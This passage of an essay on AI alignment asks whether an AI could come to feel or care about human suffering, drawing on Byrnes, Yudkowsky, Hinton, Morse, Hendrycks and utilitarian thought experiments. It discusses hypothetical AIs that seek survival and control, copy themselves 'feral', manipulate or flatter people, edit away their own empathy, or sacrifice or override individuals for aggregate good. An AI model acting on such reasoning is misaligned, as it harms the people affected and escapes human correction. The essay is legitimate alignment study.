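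Yet most people flinch when they see someone take a hard punch to the stomach, even as adults, after years in which punches to other people have never hurt them. If errors in reward models are corrected so quickly, this one should have disappeared. Byrnes replied that flinching takes almost no effort. Suppose a movement in the corner of your eye means a blow to the stomach only 2% of the time. You would tense up needlessly about fifty times for each time it protected you, which would still be worthwhile. So there is little benefit in learning quickly from these false alarms. He added that he rarely sees anyone get punched in person, and that he might stop flinching if he saw it every day.

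This explanation seems right for flinching, but a habit that persists because it does little harm can't explain why people sometimes endure torture or upend their lives for others. Those choices do so much harm to the people who make them that a learning system should detect any mistake behind them. A superintelligence that kept only a minor leftover reaction to human pain might hesitate briefly and then carry out its plan anyway.

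Another suggestion in the discussion was that the prediction may be correct. In a very social species, other people's wellbeing often predicts one's own. If Nadia drives Tom to work and can't do it with a toothache, her pain makes him worse off, say by 0.2 on average. Then the correct weights are w = −0.2 and v = −0.8, and further learning will preserve them. But they are correct only while he needs the lift. If Tom buys a car, w returns to 0. Byrnes compares this sort of kindness to flattery, which stops when the flatterer has nothing left to gain.

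Matthew Barnett thought that habits of good behaviour could outlast the incentives that produced them. In a society with decent laws, people learn that theft and violence usually leave them worse off, and he argued that most of them come to see these things as wrong, not just unwise. Byrnes objected that people don't usually turn good advice into morality. It is nearly always a good idea to wear shoes that fit and to use a bookmark, but nobody feels guilty about failing to do so. He suspects that people moralize rules about how to treat one another because they have an inborn drive to take pride in following the norms of people they admire. Barnett accepted that people internalize only some useful rules this way and suggested that teaching decides which. He also thought that moral scruples might help people win trust, since you would sooner leave your wallet with someone who thinks stealing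 is wrong than with someone who has calculated that it would leave them worse off. That plausibly explains why a creature might benefit from having scruples, but it doesn't explain how a learning system would acquire them by accident.

### Whether a machine would use itself as the model

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned an earlier step in the argument. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he agreed that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other person's place. He thought we do this because we have no choice. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, as one might a car, but each of us has a very similar one to experiment with. We also can't quickly rewire our brains to use a different method.

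A computer program could instead build a separate model of Nadia, using different algorithms if these suited her better, and keep that model from affecting its own motives. Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI to put its own mind into a state like hers, which would be risky and messy. It could treat her as a complicated machine with levers, some of which produce useful results when pulled in the right order. This resembles the sandbox that shminux later described to Pearce, though Yudkowsky meant what would be convenient for an AI rather than what a careful designer would build.

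Yudkowsky was writing before large neural networks that learn from human text, and his example was an AI that works out which action will produce the most paperclips and then takes it. Millidge agrees that such a system would have no empathy. His standard example is AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfect agent, which could simulate your mind exactly and feel nothing when it upset you. AIXI can look up the value of any situation, so it doesn't have to guess from experience. Millidge's argument applies only to systems that learn what to value from examples. Real systems often do, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle whether they would have empathy.

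Yudkowsky's doubt still matters for learned systems, because using oneself as a model saves effort only if one resembles the person one is predicting. People can use their own reactions to predict how someone else will respond to toothache, but an AI spread across several data centres has no teeth and can copy itself, so its reactions might be a poor guide to a human's. Millidge concedes that an AI's very different body could lead it to represent itself and humans separately. He hopes that training it on human writing and giving it goals that matter to people would bring those representations closer together. That training will probably teach an AI a great deal about toothache, but it is less clear that the AI would represent toothache similarly to any state of its own.

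Even where the codes overlap, the preference that spills over might not be the one we want. Another commenter on his essay pointed out that if I model your love of chocolate on my own preferences, I may end up wanting chocolate for myself rather than wanting you to have some, which is worse for you if there is only one bar. An AI that modelled itself on ambitious people could pick up their ambitions in the same way.

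A superintelligence might also stop modelling us so closely. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that people who find it unpleasant to imagine another person's feelings can simply not imagine them, and that this does them no harm if the other person has no power. A kidnapper can ignore his hostage's feelings, even though the hostage thinks constantly about the kidnapper's mood. A superintelligence would be in the kidnapper's position, at least once it no longer depended on us.

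### What would keep it from being trained away

Spillover protects other people only if something prevents the agent from learning that their pain does it no harm. A permanent penalty on large weights helps a little. If Tom's learning minimizes his squared errors for the two kinds of pain plus 0.1 × (w² + v²), he settles at about w = −0.08 and v = −0.84. He will permanently mind Nadia's pain, but only about a twelfth as much as his own. He will also slightly underestimate how bad his own pain is, and a designer who wanted accurate predictions would try to fix that.

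Designers could hide the information about whose pain it is. Then v would have nothing to act on, and Tom would have to treat both pains alike. But an agent needs that information to survive, for example to know when its own hand is on a stove. Byrnes thinks it would be difficult to let the rest of a mind use this information while keeping it from the reward model. A recent line of experiments takes a milder approach and trains language models to represent themselves and others more similarly.

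They could also stop the learning early, while w was still −0.5. Byrnes's later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), describes a dilemma that this would run into. If an AI keeps updating its gut reactions, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps created by new technology, where the feedback no longer matches what its designers intended. If it stops updating them, the rest of its understanding will keep changing, and the old reactions may no longer mean what they did. An AI with a frozen dislike of "pain" might later revise its idea of pain and decide that Nadia's doesn't count. Byrnes tentatively prefers to keep updating, partly because people already live with the risks of that, but continued updating would remove the spillover.

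The remaining possibility is that the brain treats these errors differently from others. Byrnes suggested in a comment on Millidge's essay that the brain may detect when a thought simulates somebody else and then withhold the correction. Millidge similarly thinks the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the person is a friend or an enemy and rewards or punishes accordingly. This could produce sympathy, or delight in a rival's bad luck.

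By this point Millidge and Byrnes both expect lasting concern for others to require more than modelling them on oneself. Millidge accepted that strong optimization would probably remove the effect, and he called it a "base signal" that designers would have to develop through further training. He said most of the work would lie in making it reliable. Byrnes thinks the overlap between self and other may be an ingredient in our social instincts.

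### A drive built for the purpose

The most direct way to preserve w is to change the reward. Suppose Tom's brain gives him a reward of −0.3 whenever he believes that Nadia is in pain, whether or not her pain affects him in any other way. The correct weights are then w = −0.3 and v = −0.7, so learning, which previously removed his concern for her, now maintains it.

Byrnes thinks that people are built roughly like this. Sutskever told Patel that evolution has clearly given us social desires, such as the wish to be in good standing, but that he knew of no good hypothesis about how. A gene can connect a reward to a smell because the nose has sensors for smells, but there is no sensor for being well liked. Sutskever had wondered whether evolution connected rewards to activity at a particular location in the brain. He rejected this idea because children who lose half their brain still develop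 all the usual regions in the remaining half.

Byrnes worked on the same problem for years. He published a proposed circuit in 2024 and used it to explain everyday behaviour in a series of posts in 2025. In his 2026 post, he considers what would happen if engineers put something similar into a future AI that learned the way a brain does. He concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people enjoy the thought that a friend is happy and dislike the thought that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes them enjoy the thought that someone they admire feels good about them, and he believes it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the reversed versions that humans also have, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

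Neither drive involves merging. Sympathy Reward can work only in a mind that distinguishes Nadia's feelings from its own, since the reward depends on how *she* feels. This fits the rival view, on which one cares about someone as a separate person. But it isn't quite concern, because a mind that cared only about the reward might try to believe that she was fine. Byrnes notes that people do something like this, and that they avoid empathizing with a suffering person when that feels better. He hopes the reward will teach an AI to want her to be well, as food teaches a child to want dinner. Sympathy Reward makes that more likely than accidental spillover does, but doesn't guarantee it.

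Byrnes also worries that a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips to maximize pleasure. He would rely on Approval Reward to restrain it, by making the AI proud of respecting what people want. But an AI that craved approval could learn to flatter people or alter their brains, and he finds it hard to predict how the two rewards would work together. The AI would also need to sympathize with the right things. Humans seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which is why people care about family members and not bacteria, and sometimes about teddy bears. A machine with badly chosen detectors could ignore people, or give teddy bears resources that people needed.

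Building the drive would require a way to find the AI's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its reward. One of his ideas is to let the AI watch many videos of people, then look inside it for the concepts it has formed and label them. He admits he has no great plan for controlling such a system's motives.

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the simpler proposal that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. A mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. At a conference in Las Vegas, he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and get more control (Fortune, 2025). He thought it wouldn't work to keep such machines permanently subservient, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers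 to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

Hinton's proposal is another version of concern without merging, since a mother knows that her baby's colic isn't hers. He also answers the worry that the concern might not last, saying in a remark quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues* that most AI mothers that care about us would choose to keep the instinct, since losing it could mean our deaths. This is Bostrom's point about agents protecting their goals, applied to a kind goal. It gives a machine that already cares a reason not to edit the caring out, but no reason for other machines to start caring. It also wouldn't stop further training from weakening the instinct if the machine had no say in the training.

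Mothers are also poor evidence that care arises simply from modelling others on oneself. Byrnes points out in the discussion of his post on empathy that mice have particular hormones and groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, for looking after their young. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Hinton himself said that mothers are biologically wired to nurture their children and face social pressure to do so, and he conceded that the technical details of doing the same for an AI were unclear. Evolution built the instinct that babies rely on, but humans would have to build it into a superintelligence before they could rely on it.

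## Whether self-interest could widen to include humans

Davey Morse hopes that a superintelligence will count humans as part of itself, but he doubts that we could build a lasting instinct of any kind into one. In *Make Superintelligence Loving*, he argues that if engineers gave an AI a sense of self that made it worse at surviving, a rival without that handicap would replace it. So he asks which sense of self would make a superintelligence best at surviving. If it includes humans, engineers don't have to make the superintelligence unselfish.

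### Morse's argument

Put together, the two essays argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments will release many kinds of AI agents, and in the end natural selection will shape superintelligence more than its designers do.
2. Selection favours AIs that try to survive, so a superintelligence will try to survive.
3. What it protects depends on what it counts as itself. If that is only its own hardware, software and instructions, then people are tools, obstacles or bystanders.
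4. Over very long periods, an AI that counts other living things as part of itself may outlast a narrower one, because a variety of life is insurance against catastrophe.
5. An AI might also reach this view by reflection. Its hardware, code and tasks all change, and what stays the same is its striving to survive. It can find the same striving in us.
6. So a self-interested superintelligence might protect humans as part of itself.

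In *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, Morse calls the reasons in steps 4 and 5 "intuition pumps (not airtight proofs)" and accepts that a narrow self would probably do better in the short run.

Step 2 doesn't imply that a survivor has any idea of itself. A reader pointed out in the comments that a bee looks after itself without thinking about what it is, and that the most abundant living things are ocean bacteria, which number about 10^28. But a superintelligence that plans would need some self-conception, meaning a view of what "I" refers to and what would end or continue it. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether deleting one of its copies would count as dying. So step 3 seems right, at least for an AI that plans its own survival.

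### Wolves and spaniels

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts something close to the first two steps and draws the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he explains that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other companies will copy it.

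Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. His example of lions bears directly on Morse's hope. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub as his own would leave fewer descendants, so this kindness would disappear.

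In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions as lions. Breeders have selected many dogs for being gentle and obedient, and a dog that bites people may not live to have puppies. The result of selection therefore depends on who controls reproduction, and so far humans decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe, since an army could breed AIs for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

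People disagree about how close we are to that point. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the controlled case the "breeder" scenario and the uncontrolled one the "ecosystem" scenario. Boudry argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that some AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to. They also think breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complicated AI by how it behaves in tests, and tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

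Morse says in *All of Davey Morse's Comments + Replies* that we can start asking which self-models survive best without first naming the selection pressures. The example of dogs suggests that this won't get us far, since aggression may help a wolf survive but get a spaniel put down. If humans keep control of how AIs are bred, step 1 is false, and an AI that treats us well does so because we chose it. If humans lose control, step 1 is true, but the AIs are then competing under the conditions that worry Hendrycks, and Morse needs a wide self to win under them.

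### Life as insurance

Morse thinks a superintelligence's self-interest could widen to include humans, mainly because of what happened to the dinosaurs. They had dominated the land for millions of years, but after an asteroid killed them, smaller animals carried life on. Morse thinks a superintelligence alone on a barren planet would be similarly vulnerable, while one surrounded by other living things would have allies and backups.

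Human survival might matter to a self-interested AI in two ways. First, humans might help the AI itself survive, for instance by restarting its machines after a solar storm that wrecked electronics but left people unharmed. An AI with a narrow self would have the same reason to keep humans around, so this doesn't favour a wide self. Second, humans might survive in the AI's place and carry what Morse calls the torch of life. But the AI would gain nothing from that, just as the dinosaurs gained nothing from the survival of the mammals. It would value human survival in this case only if it already counted other life as itself, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

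An AI with narrow self-interest that plans well will protect humans whenever this helps it survive. An AI whose self-interest includes humans will also protect them when this doesn't help it survive, so wherever the two behave differently, the second seems to end up worse off. The best reply is probably that others would trust an AI that was attached to them unconditionally, and that their trust would make up for the loss. That could be true while the AI needs our trust, but Morse assumes a superintelligence that can get its own resources without relying on human labour.

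Humans might also be poor insurance for a superintelligence. Hendrycks agrees that variety makes a population more resilient and improves its decisions, but AIs can supply variety themselves. He says a jury is often wiser than a single expert, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers.

A commenter on Morse's essay objected that selection among individuals works faster than selection among groups, and that humans would be gone before group selection could save them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one AI in a hundred has a narrow self. The narrow AIs use no resources on anyone else and grow in number by 10% a month, while the wide ones grow by 5%. The ratio of narrow to wide AIs then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each month, and after about sixteen and a half years, 99 AIs in a hundred are narrow. If the catastrophe that would have rewarded the wide ones comes once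 in a thousand years, it will almost certainly come too late.

Morse replied that a superintelligence could see that its long-term survival depended on the group's and identify with the group from the start, without waiting for selection. This is a fair point about minds that plan, and Boudry and Friederich also expect that intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution. But foresight doesn't remove the temptation to leave the work to others. If a thousand AIs all benefit from a living planet, each does best by letting the other 999 look after it. A single AI with no rivals wouldn't have this problem, but then there would be no selection among AIs, and the argument would depend entirely on what that AI happened to want.

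Morse therefore advises laboratories to teach early systems to think on a scale of centuries, and to train them on stories and goals that treat living things as part of the systems' own group. Developers can already shape a language model's self-conception through training. By Morse's reasoning, though, the effects of that training will last only if a wide self is good for survival.

### The same striving

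In step 5, which doesn't depend on catastrophes, the AI looks for what is permanent in itself, finds a striving to survive, and recognizes the same striving in a person, a bee or a forest.

But having the same striving as somebody doesn't make him part of you. Two runners in a final may want to win equally badly, and each may see this in the other's face, but neither slows down, because each wants to win himself. The more alike their strivings are, the more they conflict. In the same way, an AI that strives to survive is striving for its own survival, not Nadia's, and if they both need the same electricity, the likeness makes things worse.

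So an AI could "identify with" Nadia, in the sense of seeing that she resembles it, and still compete with her. The identity reading also requires it to count her survival as its own. But even an AI that identified in this way with everything that strives would have to choose between the tapeworm and its human host, since both strive. A commenter on *Make Superintelligence Loving* warned that an AI that loved all life might replace us with insects if it cared about the number of individuals, or with more superintelligences if it cared about mental capacity. Morse answered that any precise specification of what to love would fade as the AI became self-interested. He also thought the most advantageous kind of love might be one that respects everything that strives to survive, though he allowed that this could be wishful thinking.

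### What relatedness could mean for a machine

Biologists have a more exact account of when selection favours helping others. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton, a British biologist, showed that a gene that makes an animal help another at its own expense will tend to spread if

rB > C.

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number the other animal gains. The r stands for relatedness, roughly the chance that the other animal inherited the same copy of the gene from a shared ancestor.

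Tom and Nadia are brother and sister, so r = 0.5. Suppose Tom helps her, and as a result he has one fewer child and she has three more. Then rB = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so a gene for this kind of helping will tend to spread. If Nadia were a stranger, r would be 0, so rB would be 0 however large B was, and the gene would tend to die out.

An AI has no genes, but its successors can inherit its code and learned weights. Its relatedness to an exact copy of itself would be 1, so selection would favour helping the copy whenever the copy gained more than the helper lost. Its relatedness to a human would be about 0, so kin selection would hardly favour helping us. Hendrycks is right about this, although he writes the inequality in Hamilton's rule the wrong way round. We are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and he wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

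The rule counts only copies of whatever makes the AI helpful, even if an AI trained on human writing inherits a great deal from us. If an AI saves Nadia's life and she goes on to have three children, there are three more people but no more helpful AIs. That changes if her children buy the model that saved their mother. Helpfulness can spread through human choice, as floppy ears did among spaniels, for as long as humans are the customers. Hendrycks makes a similar point about returning favours, which is beneficial only while the other side has something to offer.

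Shared striving doesn't raise r either. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so a trait that everyone has doesn't make any two members more related. A rival AI strives as hard as Nadia does and shares much more code with the superintelligence.

But Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, not what an individual can care about. Parents love adopted children who aren't related to them. The rule shows that kinship is unlikely to make AIs care about us, but leaves open whether something else could.

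### What became of the cells

Morse's best precedent is that separate living things have repeatedly become parts of larger ones. Single cells joined to form animals, and bacteria began living permanently inside other cells. He says the smaller units redefined the boundaries of "self".

Relatedness explains the first case fairly well. The cells of your body all come from one fertilized egg, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants in the next generation still helps pass on copies of its genes. A union of humans and AIs would be more like the second case. Our mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that weren't closely related to the microbes they joined. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the partners in such mergers come to reproduce together, so neither does well unless both do. He imagines a society that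 gives every child an AI derived from the AIs its parents used. Selection could then begin to act on the child and the AI as a pair.

So r = 0 doesn't rule out a lasting union. But such a union would take many human generations to form, and an AI that can copy itself in an afternoon has no obvious reason to wait that long. Mutual need kept the bacteria and their hosts together, and Morse's superintelligence doesn't need human labour.

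Rainey notes that in every known precedent the parts lost much of their independence. The mitochondrion, for example, has lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus controls it. He thinks humans in a union with AI could also end up "essential but subordinate", and that having invented AI would not protect us.

Most cells can pass on their genes only through the body's eggs or sperm, but a cell that turns cancerous can multiply for a while, harming the rest of the body. A few cancers even spread from one animal to another, including one in dogs and another in Tasmanian devils. Animals whose bodies controlled cancerous cells left more offspring, so our bodies limit how often cells divide, make many damaged ones destroy themselves, and send immune cells after some of those that don't.

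Bodies also discard healthy cells. A human hand begins as a paddle, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die. You shed many skin cells every day and probably don't think about them, though they were part of you. A superintelligence that regarded humanity as its body might guard humanity fiercely but care as little about individual people. It might see a person who insisted on making her own plans as a threat, like a cell that could start a tumour.

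### Kept because useful

Even if every step of Morse's argument worked, it would give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans in existence, but not a reason to care that they suffer.

Cattle show that animals can be useful to humans and still live badly. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth. By that measure, cows are one of the most successful species ever because people find them useful, yet a great many of them suffer. A farmer who calls the vet because sick cows give less milk has no such reason to treat pain that doesn't affect the milk.

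Similarly, an AI that kept humans as insurance would need some of them alive, or perhaps just frozen embryos, and several thousand people might do nearly as well as eight billion. Their pain would matter to the AI if it made them less likely to survive or less useful in an emergency. An AI that valued our striving might not object to pain at all, since people in trouble tend to strive harder.

A superintelligence that counted humans as part of itself might still not care about their suffering, because survival and comfort are different goals even within one person. A man who badly wants to live will put up with months of chemotherapy. If a superintelligence counted Nadia as part of itself and cared only about surviving, the identity reading would be true of it, but the motivation reading could still be false. It would get her to a dentist if an infected tooth threatened to kill her, but it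 would have no reason to do so if the tooth merely hurt.

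## What an agent that counted our pain as its own might do

Suppose somebody built a superintelligence that classed Nadia as part of itself and minded her toothache as much as an equally serious fault in its own hardware. It would want her tooth fixed, which is what people who hope for such a system have in mind. But it would also have billions of other people to consider, and Nadia might not like some of the ways it knew to stop her pain.

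### Welfare that depends on welfare

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) gives economists a simple way to describe an agent that is better off when somebody else is. The economist David Friedman explains its central assumption in *The Economics of Altruism*. A person's utility function describes what he values and how, and he chooses whatever gives him the highest utility. Becker assumed that an altruist's utility function includes another person's utility.

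Two altruists therefore affect each other. Call the AI A and the human, Nadia, H:

U_A = v_A + a × U_H

U_H = v_H + h × U_A

Here v_A is how well things are going for the AI apart from anything to do with Nadia, and a is how much it cares about her. Her v_H and h work in the same way. Putting the second equation into the first and rearranging gives

U_A = (v_A + a × v_H) / (1 − ah).

Suppose the AI is doing well, so v_A = 10, while Nadia's toothache makes v_H = −8. The AI and Nadia each care half as much about the other as about themselves, so a = h = 0.5. Then U_A = (10 − 4) / 0.75 = 8, and U_H = −8 + 0.5 × 8 = −4. Without the toothache, U_A would be 10 / 0.75, or about 13.3, so Nadia's pain lowers U_A by about 5.3. Nadia gets some comfort from how well the AI is doing.

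The formula divides by 1 − ah because the AI's feelings affect Nadia's, which in turn affect the AI's. If something good adds 1 to v_A, Nadia gains 0.5 from the AI's gain, the AI gains 0.25 from hers, and so on. The AI's total gain is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ... = 4/3, or 1 / (1 − 0.25).

With these numbers, the AI would give up at most 4 units of v_A to cure Nadia's toothache, although the cure is worth 8 to her. On the motivation reading, her pain would move the AI as strongly as its own, which requires a = 1. Setting a = 1 is safe if Nadia doesn't care about the AI at all. But if she grows fond of it and h rises to 0.99, U_A becomes 2 / 0.01 = 200, even though v_A and v_H add up to only 2. If the AI then has a slightly worse day and v_A falls from 10 to 7, U_A drops from 200 to −100.

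The model breaks down at ah = 1. With a = h = 1, the equations require that U_A = v_A + v_H + U_A, which can hold only if v_A and v_H add up to zero, and here they don't. If ah is greater than 1, each echo is larger than the last, so the total never settles. The formula still produces a number, but it is useless. With a = h = 2, for example, a gain for the AI lowers U_A.

Ted Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, the Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) poses a puzzle about a Romeo and a Juliet who care about each other's happiness as well as about how much spaghetti they eat. Both come with "abdominal hedonimeters", presumably gauges that let each lover see how happy the other is. Affection can also go wrong when neither lover wants anything for themselves. Seglow, in a handbook chapter on altruism, calls a world of perfect altruists logically impossible because everyone in it would be concerned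 only with the others, like two people at a door who each insist that the other go first.

A designer could avoid the echoes by having the AI count v_H (how Nadia's own life is going) and ignore whatever she feels about the AI. With a = 1, U_A is then v_A + v_H, or 2. The same method works for any number of people and produces an agent that adds everyone's welfare to its own.

### A month of pain for a thousand headaches

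Suppose this agent could make a slightly better headache pill by testing it on Nadia. The test would leave her in severe pain for a month, a loss of 100. The pill would save 1,000 other people from one mild headache each, a gain of 0.2 per person, or 200 in all. The total rises by 100, so the agent runs the test. It might feel every hour of Nadia's pain as its own and still go ahead, as a brave patient goes ahead with a painful operation.

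The same sum would be a good reason for Nadia to have a knee operation, if one terrible month gave her 1,000 days that were each better by 0.2. Most people would call the operation sensible and the pill test monstrous. The difference is that the person who suffers through the operation also gets the good days.

This is the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) used it against classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total satisfaction. He thought people most naturally arrive at that view by applying to a whole society a principle that suits one person, who may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. To do so, they imagine a spectator who sympathizes perfectly with everyone and experiences their desires "as if these desires were his own". The spectator combines all these desires into one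 system and satisfies as much of it as he can, like a shopper with a fixed budget. Rawls objected that this treats many people as one. He argued that the right principle for anything depends on what that thing is, and that a society consists of distinct people with separate aims.

Rawls's spectator closely resembles Pearce's superintelligence, which would feel other people's pain as its own. Pearce sees such a mind as a reason for hope, but Rawls used the spectator to explain what he thought was wrong with utilitarianism.

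Utilitarians answer, as Rawls reports, that sacrificing a few people for the many seldom produces the greatest total well-being in practice, so societies do best by following strict rules against it. This is a good answer for human officials, who miscalculate, have favourites and frighten the public. It is weaker for a superintelligence, which might correctly identify the rare exceptions. In Rawls's view, Nadia's safety would then depend on whether sacrificing her happened to increase the total.

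Robert Nozick put the objection more bluntly than Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that when we sacrifice one person for the sake of society, no larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. There are only different people, and we have used one of them to benefit the rest.

A merged agent might reply that it *is* that larger being. If it felt both Nadia's month of pain and the relief of a thousand people, it would have both the loss and the gain. But Nadia would still spend the month in pain without feeling anybody's headache lift, because the agent's merging with her wouldn't give her access to anyone else's experiences.

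Parfit's reductionism suggests a different reply. It holds that a person's unity over time consists only of links such as memory and character. If that is all that makes Nadia's life one life, the line between her and the thousand others is less deep than Rawls and Nozick assumed, and the separateness of persons may deserve less weight. This argument requires only that each person be less unified than she seems, not that humanity be one enormous person.

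Parfit saw that the same thought could make people stricter. If Nadia at seventy will have only weak links to Nadia at ten, then making the child suffer for the old woman's benefit starts to look like making one person suffer for another. A reductionist might therefore apply principles of fairness within lives as well as between them, while giving those principles less weight everywhere. Parfit also distinguished compensating someone for a loss from outweighing it. Other people's relief can't compensate Nadia, but it might still outweigh her suffering. His argument therefore makes the pill test somewhat easier to defend, though the boundary between people would have to be very shallow for sparing them a thousand mild headaches to justify a month of agony.

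### Hardship that only she may choose

A merged agent could treat Nadia badly even if nobody else stood to gain or lose. Suppose she wants to swim the English Channel, and training will leave her cold and sore for months. The agent might calculate that the swim isn't worth the discomfort and cancel her support boat. Or it might calculate that she would be happiest as a surgeon and arrange for her to spend the next decade in medical training.

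People often do this sort of thing to themselves. A man might hide his own cigarettes to help himself quit, but he would be interfering if he hid his neighbour's. The difference is who makes the decision. Rawls's objection to adding up welfare doesn't explain it, because in each case the gains and losses go to the same person. An agent that classed Nadia as part of itself might not think to ask her before deciding.

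The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do in the part of the world that is properly theirs. One of his examples is Jim, who watches trashy television. An agent that wanted the most pleasure possible would notice that Jim could get more from Mozart. Most people who noticed this would leave Jim alone or perhaps lend him a record. But a merged agent would see Jim's evening as in a sense its own, and may want him to spend it differently.

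Parents do impose hardship on small children, who need vaccinations and can't yet judge whether a sore arm is worth it. A superintelligence might think adults are in the same position, and it might know much better than Nadia whether she would enjoy surgery. But adults' right to run their own lives doesn't depend on how well they do it. An accountant who understands his client's money far better than she does still can't move it without her permission.

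### Ending the pain by ending the person

Taken literally, the hope that a superintelligence would take human *suffering* as its own leaves out everything good in people's lives. Suppose that over the next year Nadia will have enjoyment worth 300 and pain worth 8. An agent that shared only her pain would count that year as −8, but as 0 if she died painlessly tonight.

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart objected in 1958 to Karl Popper's proposal to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with the aim of the least avoidable suffering. Smart imagined a ruler, the "benevolent world-exploder", with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so under Popper's aim the ruler would have a duty to use it. By the same reasoning, even a slightly painful murder could be a favour to the victim,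 since the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

Simon Knutsson traces this argument to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made it against his own moral theory. People who want to end suffering know it well. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?*, a page about using biotechnology to abolish suffering, opens with the complaint that the easiest way to do so would be to blow up the world.

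Popper had other principles that might restrain the ruler, including one against tyranny. Smart replied that tyranny is bad mostly because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the explosion. Another objection is that any real attempt to destroy humanity would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. That is an excellent reason for a human not to try, but a superintelligence might be able to succeed without causing suffering.

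Counting enjoyment as well as pain solves part of the problem, because Nadia's year is then worth 292 and the agent wants her to have it. But the agent might be able to use the same food, electricity and living space to support another being whose year was worth 3,000. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarianism is therefore as deadly as negative utilitarianism, in theory and with enough power. Pearce conceded something close to this about bliss.

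### Turning the feeling down

A superintelligence that felt bad about Nadia's toothache could also leave both her and her tooth as they are and reduce how bad it feels. In the economists' equations, that means lowering a. With a = h = 0.5 and Nadia in pain, the AI's utility was 8. If it set a to 0, its utility would rise to 10.

If a stayed at 0.5 and the cure took nothing from the AI's own v_A, curing her would raise its utility to 13.3, which is more than the 10 it would get by ceasing to care. If the cure lowered its v_A by 3, helping would give it (10 − 3) / 0.75, or about 9.3. That is better than putting up with her pain at 8 but worse than ceasing to care. An AI that couldn't or wouldn't change a would give up as much as 4 of its v_A for the cure. One that was willing and able to change a would give up at most 2.5, and would stop caring if the cure required more.

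Whether the AI would do this depends on what "utility" means. Economists usually mean only that an agent would choose one thing over another, as Friedman explains. If the AI prefers Nadia to be well in this sense, it has no reason to lower a, because doing so would make it less likely to help her without making her any better off. Bostrom's point about agents protecting their goals applies here. But if U_A is a feeling that the AI tries to improve, it can do so by lowering a. Seglow observes that even a perfect altruist, on this model, attends only to his own utility and merely gets it from another person's success. An agent like that could change the source of its utility if it had the means.

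To escape their distress at another person's suffering, people mostly have to look away or leave, and psychologists have run experiments in which people can either help a suffering stranger or escape. A superintelligence with access to its own code might be able to turn off its distress easily. The worry that it would do this instead of helping applies most directly to the experience reading. It applies to the motivation reading only if the AI is moved by its own bad state rather than Nadia's.

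### Whether it would also share our wish to live

Defenders of the hope can object that this merging is strangely selective. Nadia wants her tooth to stop hurting, but she also wants to stay alive, swim the Channel and keep strangers from testing pills on her. An agent that really took on her point of view would take on these wishes too, so it wouldn't blow her up to cure her toothache any more than she would blow herself up.

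This is a good reply to Smart. Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own, and says that if aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. In *Exit duty generator*, the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry proposes a similar fix to negative utilitarianism. He wants us to reduce the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". Where meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, he defers the case for fuller ethical analysis rather than simply going by the total.

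An agent that went by the total would still run the pill test if the numbers were large enough. Suppose Nadia hates being used so much that her loss is 180 instead of 100. The thousand headaches still outweigh it by 20. The agent has counted her objection as an additional loss, but she wanted it to decide whether the test went ahead.

An agent that shared everyone's wishes would also share the cruel ones. Rawls objected that utilitarians have to count the pleasure people take in keeping others down. An agent that felt a bully's satisfaction as its own would have some reason to give him people to bully. Carlsmith thinks sadists are one of the counterexamples to the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences.

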